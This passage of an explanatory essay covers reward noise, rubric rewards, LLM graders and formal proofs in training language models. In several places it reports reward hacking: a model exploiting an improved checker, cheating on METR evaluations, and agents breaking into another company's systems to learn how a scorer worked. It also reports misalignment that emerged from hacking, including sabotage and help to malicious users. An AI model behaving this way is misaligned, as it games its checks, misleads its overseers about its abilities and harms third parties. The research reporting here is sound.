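The uncertainty is larger than some of these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the team measured the results on only 90 problems.

The method of reversing whole groups helps explain why the model coped so well. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

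$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A$$

At an error rate of 20%, the average update points in the right direction at 60% of its usual strength. The signal from the tests disappears only at 50%. Errors that affect attempts separately can also change which attempt in a group looks best. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts 10% of the time, the model's best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed the results of whole groups and 90.0% with accurate rewards. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs.

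Random errors can also be corrected if their rates are known. Cai's team replaced the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - b}{1 - a - b}$$

With 20% false rejections and 10% false acceptances, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, which ordinary GRPO's normalization would undo, so the team bypassed that normalization. A second version of the method needs only the rate of false rejections, which is easier to estimate by having a language model recheck a sample of rejected answers.

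In experiments with the same error rates, both corrections brought results close to those with accurate rewards. Without the corrections, one Llama model also got worse outside mathematics. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while training with accurate rewards left the score unchanged. Random errors can therefore do more harm than they did in the programming experiments.

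### When the errors repeat

A wrong answer key produces the same grading errors every time. If the key to the pencil problem listed 16, more attempts would not average out the mistake, and the model would earn reward only for giving that wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of error in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, starting with the dataset behind one of the results in *Spurious Rewards*. In that result, rewarding particular wrong answers had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as rewarding right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers labeled wrong were right. When they removed these and trained the same model again, it scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box.

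The wrong answers had come from the model itself, so it could easily reproduce them. Training with the wrong answer key earned the model more than twice as much reward as training with the correct one, and its output became less varied. Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised pass@k above the base model's at every value of $k$ that Zhu and Kang reported. This supports the view that accurate checks can extend what a model solves.

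They also tested human errors. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 (62%) of 600 sampled tasks that ask for a database query to answer a question in English. Five models trained on the corrected tasks scored 5.7% to 12.1% higher than the same models trained on the originals. The correction method that needs only the rate of false rejections did not reliably help, because the errors affect particular questions and an average rate doesn't show which ones.

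The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found a 1.5% loss when 10% of the mathematics answers were wrong, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' result at a similar error rate. Plesner and colleagues also state that their experiments do not represent persistent blind spots. The results are compatible if a modest number of scattered errors does little harm in training but the model learns consistent ones.

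Cai's team created a more consistent error by making false rejections depend on an answer's format. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training without a correction lowered a small Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the team's corrections raised it to more than 31%, even though the corrections assumed a constant error rate. Even a rough correction can therefore help when the error affects many questions in a similar way.

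### From a small fault to a learned strategy

A fault that a model can exploit is much worse than random error, and the best possible model under the RLHF objective shows why. That model multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's average reward. Suppose the starting model is right 1% of the time on a hard task, the checker never rejects correct work, and $\beta = 0.1$.

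In the first case, the checker accepts 0.5% of wrong answers at random. Each wrong answer has an average reward of 0.005, so its probability is multiplied by about 1.05, while a correct answer's probability is multiplied by about 22,000. The optimal model is right 99.5% of the time.

In the second case, the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 0.5% of the starting model's attempts, and rejects all other wrong answers. The accepted wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one, so training makes both more common. The optimal model is right 66% of the time and gives the accepted wrong answer 33% of the time.

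| Starting pass rate | Right after training, random fault | Right after training, repeatable fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 17% |

In both cases, the check wrongly rewarded about 1 attempt in 200 at the start. The error rate that a developer measures before training is therefore a poor predictor of how many rewards will be wrong afterward. Real training does not reach this optimum, but the effect is in the same direction.

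This is reward hacking, and Huang and colleagues observed it. They first combined an answer-matching program with a small language model that rechecked whatever the program rejected. With this combination, a Qwen model's average score on mathematics was 57.3%, up from 55.0% with the program alone. They then fine-tuned the language model to check answers better. Among answers the program had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

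Training against the improved checker went worse. After about 450 steps, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model's answers fell steeply. The model had found responses that the checker accepted but that did not solve the problem. The model's best score before the collapse was 55.6%, barely above the result with the program alone. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict how well it would work in training. The same is partly true of models that grade by rubric, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*.

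Checkers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easier to fool than checkers trained to give only the verdict. When the team trained a model against a verdict-only checker, the checker's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessments throughout. Larger checkers were usually harder to fool, but they could still be fooled.

### Cheating in frontier models

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the estimate depended on how it scored cheating attempts, and it did not consider the figures robust.

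Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks of a certain length, but cheats on 15 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure and 53% if the evaluators discard those attempts. The scoring rule therefore decides whether tasks of that length fall within the model's time horizon. None of the three rules is clearly right, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly.

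Agents can also go outside the task to learn how they are scored. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) examined whether learning to cheat changes a model's behavior elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage in coding work, although the training had not rewarded these other behaviors. Because the researchers supplied the information about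 hacks, the experiment does not show how often a model would develop these behaviors without it.

Ordinary safety training with RLHF made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent. Three remedies did help:

- preventing the reward hacking in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable in that setting

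Inoculation prompting, the last of these remedies, works even though the model still learns the hack. A likely reason is that a shortcut the model is allowed to take no longer counts as misconduct, so learning it does not encourage misconduct in general. But a model that earns its reward through a faulty check still gets no practice at the work the check was supposed to measure, so only the first remedy protects the value of the training.

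### Who finds the faults

Defenders of automatic checks reply that a checker can be repaired. Once someone notices that a program rejects "six", a line of code fixes the mistake for every later attempt, whereas correcting a tired rater's judgment fixes only one label. The gains from Huang's combined checker and from Zhu and Kang's corrected database tasks show that such repairs are worth making, though much of the work still involves people.

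| Fault | How it came to light | Who judged the disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys for database questions | Review of all 600 tasks | Two researchers, and a third when they disagreed |
| Right answers labeled wrong in mathematics | Review of 20 examples, then of the whole dataset | GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, with samples checked by hand |
| A checker exploited during training | Reward rose while a second assessment fell | GPT-4o, after comparison with two human annotators |

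In the second row, people checked 100 of the language model's final judgments and found no errors, so the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Models can therefore do most of the reading, while people confirm that the models are reliable. This works only as long as people can recognize a right answer, and it adds the reviewing model's blind spots to people's.

False rejections are easier to find than false acceptances. When a strong model keeps failing a task, or keeps giving the same answer, which differs from the answer key, a reviewer has a reason to look at the task. OpenAI's audit started from such failures. A false acceptance looks like success, so nobody has an obvious reason to inspect it. False acceptances also do more harm on hard tasks. One warning sign is a reward that rises while a separate measure of quality does not, as in Huang's experiment, but seeing it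 requires a second measure that doesn't share the check's fault.

A checker can also have faults that the model in training never exploits. The language model in Huang's first combined checker caused no trouble in training, but deliberate attempts to fool it often succeeded. The team suspects that the model in training was too weak to find those faults. If so, developers cannot rely on a checker's good record when they reuse it to train a stronger model.

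Human judgment also limits automatic checks, but at a different point than it limits rankings. A rater has to judge each new response or train a reward model to do so. Someone maintaining a checker has to define success and notice when the checker departs from that definition. This is easy for factoring, however capable the model becomes, because multiplying the factors checks any answer. For a competition problem, someone must be able to confirm that the stored answer is correct. For a large program, someone must foresee which behavior the tests should cover, and this gets harder as the program does more than its reviewers can follow.

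Damani and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training a discriminator to recognize human work, which discouraged cheating without anyone having to identify the fault in the tests. But a correct solution of a kind nobody has demonstrated would also lose reward, because it wouldn't resemble human work. This weakens the main advantage of automatic checks, which is that they can reward work no person would have produced.

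## Whether checks can be built for work without an answer key

Nobody can write an answer key for a summary of the bridge article, but an editor could write a checklist. A good summary gives the date of the closure, the reason, the detour and the reopening date, and includes no dates that aren't in the article. A language model can check the summary against each item separately, and a program can add up the results to produce a reward. Optimists expect developers to make most work checkable in similar ways. Skeptics answer that the editor is still using judgment, now to choose the items instead of to rank summaries, so the editor's idea of a good summary still limits the model.

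The blog post *rethinking verifiability* argues that work that is hard to check as a whole often has parts that are easy to check, and that a model can build those checks while it works. If a programming request comes without tests, the model can write some from the instructions and then search for code that passes them. But a model that misreads the request will probably write tests with the same mistake, and its code will pass them. The post accepts that the model's own checks are only a means of passing the real one, and that a reward model for open-ended work approximates the judgment of the people it replaces.

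Most of these methods therefore still use human judgment at some point. They differ in how often people have to supply it and whether a model can become better than the people who supplied it.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

The criteria in a rubric usually have weights. Once a grader, normally a language model, has decided which ones a response meets, a common formula for the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

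where $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is positive for something a good response does and negative for a fault. A response that does everything right and has none of the listed faults earns 1. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

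One question in their medical dataset describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the question's rubric to two invented responses. Response A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, without a warning. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

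| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | Met | |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | | |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | Met | |
| Notes that the values indicate severe acidosis | 2 | | |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Met | |
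| **Reward** | | 7/22 = 0.32 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

Response A recommends the dose that the reference answer warns against, yet it gets more than three quarters of B's reward. Gunjal and colleagues used different weights in their experiments with weighted sums: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed fault. With these weights, A still gets 0.32 but B gets 0.49, so B's lead nearly doubles even though the grader's verdicts are the same. Someone has to decide how much a missing warning matters, and the grader can't settle that by reading more carefully.

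### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. As with other raters, this agreement doesn't show that the grader or the doctors are right.

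By these criteria, models have already done better than physicians. In tests with models from September 2024, doctors could improve the models' responses by editing them, while responses that doctors wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited responses from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' responses. This fits the argument that judging an answer is easier than writing one, since people can list what a good answer should contain and still leave some of it out when they write their own. It is weaker evidence that the models know more medicine, because a thorough response can score points for details that a busy doctor would not bother to include.

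Averages also hide rare failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that scores on HealthBench fall by a third when only the worst cases count, and that models remain unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Training on the average reward does little to correct a dangerous answer that a model gives only occasionally.

### What rubrics add in training

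Gunjal and colleagues at the data-labeling company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded 16 attempts at each prompt. The best results came from having the grader read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, rather than from adding up the weights of individual rubric items.

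In a smaller experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which allowed a comparison with the physicians' own rubrics.

| Feedback in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall score, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
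| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

This model improved more from training with experts' criteria than from training on experts' answers. A language model could write criteria about as useful as the physicians' when it had a good answer to work from, but without one the score fell by 3.9 points. Model-written rubrics therefore reduced the human work but did not eliminate it, because a person or a stronger model still had to supply a good answer.

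HealthBench favors rubric-based training because it scores responses against the same kind of criteria. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to write responses that this particular model scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because its questions are multiple-choice. The best rubric method scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than training on overall scores without a rubric, compared with up to 31% higher on HealthBench.

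A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Exact weights mattered less than the bicarbonate example suggests, since removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance did no harm. Removing the negative criteria made no difference either. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at writing negative criteria, because writing a useful one requires anticipating how responses will go wrong.

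Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics to penalize faulty reasoning steps a check of the final answer would miss.

### How good the grader has to be

Once a rubric exists, a grader has to apply it to every attempt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) compared graders. Its researchers, who include the team that randomly reversed test results in the programming experiments, screened 52 language models, selected 12 as graders and used them to train Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the results and provided the reference verdicts for judging each grader.

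Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost \$133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and \$0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. Most of the difference came from the price per token, since Opus used only about four times as many tokens. Across all the comparisons, models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of 1.0 point below the best-trained model. But the researchers picked that grader after seeing the results. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% agreement left an average gap of 2.7 points. On HealthBench's mixed set of hard and easier tasks, the gap was 6.2 points, and the trained model achieved less than half of the available improvement.

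The next table gives scores on the hard HealthBench tasks. F1 measures a grader's agreement with the reference models. It combines precision, the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that were right, with recall, the share of truly met criteria that the grader found.

| Grader | F1 | Score, 8-billion model | Score, 1.7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34 | 26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 28 | 21 |
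| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8 | 6 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21 | 3 |
| No training | | 16 | 8 |

As graders, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the references equally well, but training with one roughly doubled the larger model's score and training with the other halved it. The researchers could not explain the drop. With LFM2 24B as grader, the smallest model's responses shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. In the legal and financial runs, responses grew until they nearly filled the 5,000-token limit, and by the end 35% to 96% of them were cut off. The study did not test whether the models had learned to exploit their graders.

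The references are language models, so a habit that all such models score too highly would look like improvement. The three references agreed on 81.5% of 454 criteria. Two people reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers did not train any model with one of the three references as grader, so the study shows that some cheap graders do nearly as well as others in the pool, not that they match the most expensive ones. The researchers also did not repeat runs under controlled conditions, so small gaps may be due to chance.

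All the researchers are affiliated with Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data. The company would benefit if developers spent less on graders and more on expert rubrics, though the arithmetic supports that advice. A full HealthBench run graded about 96,000 attempts on 3,600 prompts, so it used each rubric about 27 times. Grading them all would cost about \$12,800 with Opus and \$43 with Gemma. If a doctor earning \$150 an hour had spent 20 minutes on each rubric, the rubrics would have cost \$180,000.

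Graders have more trouble checking a claim against the world than checking a response against a list. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer that says George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. The answer seems to match a source that gives 1949 as the publication year, but Orwell wrote the novel in 1948. The team had one group of annotators mark whether each sentence in an answer matched its sources. A second group then researched whether the sentence was true and wrote down their reasoning.

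People had to judge every sentence to produce these labels. A reward model trained on them improved the correctness of another model's answers by up to 30.3%. But the reward model was still weak at spotting false sentences. Its F1 was only 0.34, so its precision, its recall or both were no higher than about a third.

### What a formal proof settles

Mathematics has a stricter check for work without an answer key. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, unless there is a bug in the small core program that does the checking.

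People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtracting 78 from 70 gives 0. If the teacher in the pencil problem had promised 78 pencils and bought only 70, a careless formal version would allow a valid proof that she wasn't short any pencils. A mistaken definition can also describe nothing, in which case Lean will accept a proof that everything fitting the definition has any given property.

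Translation mistakes do little harm during training. AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, practiced on machine-translated problems. If a translation changed a problem's meaning, a proof of the changed statement was still valid, so the reward was still correct. Faithful translation matters when somebody wants the answer to a particular question, so people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. A developer therefore needs expert judgment only once for each result that people intend to use, however many attempts the system makes.

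In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested this approach on open problems. They propose formal proof as a remedy for the unreliability that limits language models in mathematical research. Informal proofs are slow to check. OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems without formal proofs in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

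### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

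OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

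Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors, but it does not check whether a result is new, important or intelligible. OpenAI had earlier published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the model wrote a Lean proof of each result, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. According to Melissa Lee, a mathematician colleague of hers could not understand one of the 722 manuscripts, which was on one of his favorite problems.

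When the model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, someone else has to check that the statement matches the original question. Many people can do this for a famous conjecture. It is harder for the more obscure problems in the collection, some so specific that mathematicians wondered whether the model had posed them itself.

### Models that check their own proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and paid experts to score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The grading model received more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

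The checker could still give a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that didn't exist. Experts therefore also graded the checker's critiques, and the team trained a second checker on those grades to test whether the flaws were real. When the second checker's verdicts were added to the first checker's reward, the average quality of the first checker's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second checker also measured that quality, so part of the increase may come from the first checker learning what the second scores highly.

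The team then trained a model to write proofs and grade itself. With a correctly formatted response, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the checker's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-critique. The table assumes that $m$ is 1.

| Checker's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
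|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The training rewards a model more for admitting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and most for fixing it. Before this training, a model that wrote and graded a proof in one response tended to mark it correct even when the separate checker easily found mistakes.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find. The team had the checker write several critiques of each new proof and used further checks to confirm the reported flaws. If these checks confirmed enough of the harshest critiques, the proof received the score given in those critiques. If they confirmed no flaws in any critique, the proof counted as correct. This procedure replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with experts'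 judgments.

Repeating a critique helps only with flaws the checker can sometimes detect. If each critique independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 critiques all miss it is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. If the checker can never detect that kind of flaw, 64 critiques are no better than one, just as extra raters cannot remove a bias they share.

Experts graded the final proofs. The model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that a model can surpass nearly everyone who might have written its demonstrations. But people already knew how to solve these problems and could recognize a correct proof, so the results don't show how well the checker works when experts can't do either.

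### Checking every step

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) proposes checking each step of a task instead of only the result. The method, PLVR, keeps the base model's weights fixed and assembles a program from ten kinds of step, some of them ordinary code and others small language models trained for one operation. Every step has a contract, a set of conditions its output must meet.

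In one step, for example, a small model expands terms in a text using a fixed dictionary. Free text is usually hard to check, but here code can confirm that the original words remain in the same order and that everything added comes from the dictionary. Weaker contracts can reject an output that breaks a stated condition, but an output that meets the condition may still be wrong. Contracts of this weaker kind are used to check whether a list of subtasks covers everything a user requested, and Bhat relies on testing rather than proof.

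To learn a program, PLVR compares its output with a known answer and works backward to find what each earlier step must have produced. On a programming benchmark and a benchmark of customer-service-style conversations with tools, models of about 30 billion parameters using PLVR scored an average of 27.8 points higher than models trained with reinforcement learning. When Bhat, who works at the company CoreThink AI, replaced the guided search with random choices from the same permitted programs, the median program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker evidence because Bhat used other developers' published models, matched with PLVR on training data or on size, rather than training new ones under identical conditions.

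PLVR still needs a short answer key for each new task, about 100 examples with known answers. Bhat also excludes summarization and open-ended writing, where quality is a matter of judgment. A contract could confirm that every date in a summary of the bridge article appears in the article, but it could not determine that residents need the reopening date more than the engineer's name.

### How to tell whether a model has passed its judges

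The methods put human judgment in different places, so different evidence would show that a model had gone beyond it.

| Method | What people must judge | How often | Evidence of passing the human cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Criteria and weights, or a reference answer | Once per prompt | Better real-world results than the rubric's writers achieve |
| Language model as grader | A sample of its verdicts | For each new grader, and again as the trained model changes | Later events support the grader where it disagreed with experts |
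| Formal proof | Whether the statement means what was intended | Once per result that people want to use | An accepted proof of an agreed statement that nobody could prove |
| Self-checking model | Early proofs and critiques | At the start, then in audits | Lean confirms proofs that experts could not assess |
| Checks on each step | Contracts, and about 100 known answers | Once per set of steps, plus the answers for each task | Success on tasks that the contracts' designers cannot do |

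People can be limited in what they can write or in what they can judge, and most of the evidence so far concerns writing. GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' written responses, but on criteria that physicians had chosen. DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored the best Putnam contestant, though experts could still grade its proofs. Formal proof is the strongest candidate for getting past both limits, because people can rely on a proof that a checker has accepted without being able to follow it, as long as they agree on the statement being proved.

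Lean could also test the self-checking models. Researchers could take proofs that passed all 64 critiques, sort them by how hard experts found them to grade, and translate a sample into Lean. A translation can fail for reasons other than a mistake in the proof, so they would count only errors that someone could confirm. If the share of faulty proofs was no higher among those that experts disagreed on or gave up grading, the checker would no longer be limited by its human labels. If the share was higher, the experts' judgment would still limit the checker.

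Most work graded by rubric has no such outside check, so researchers would have to measure the effects of the work. For the bridge article, they could give residents either the editor's own summary or one by a model trained on the editor's checklist, then compare how many in each group took the right detour. If the model's summary led more residents to take it, that would show the model had become a better writer than the editor. If further training kept raising the model's checklist score but no longer increased the number of residents who took the right detour, the checklist would have become the limit on the model's improvement.
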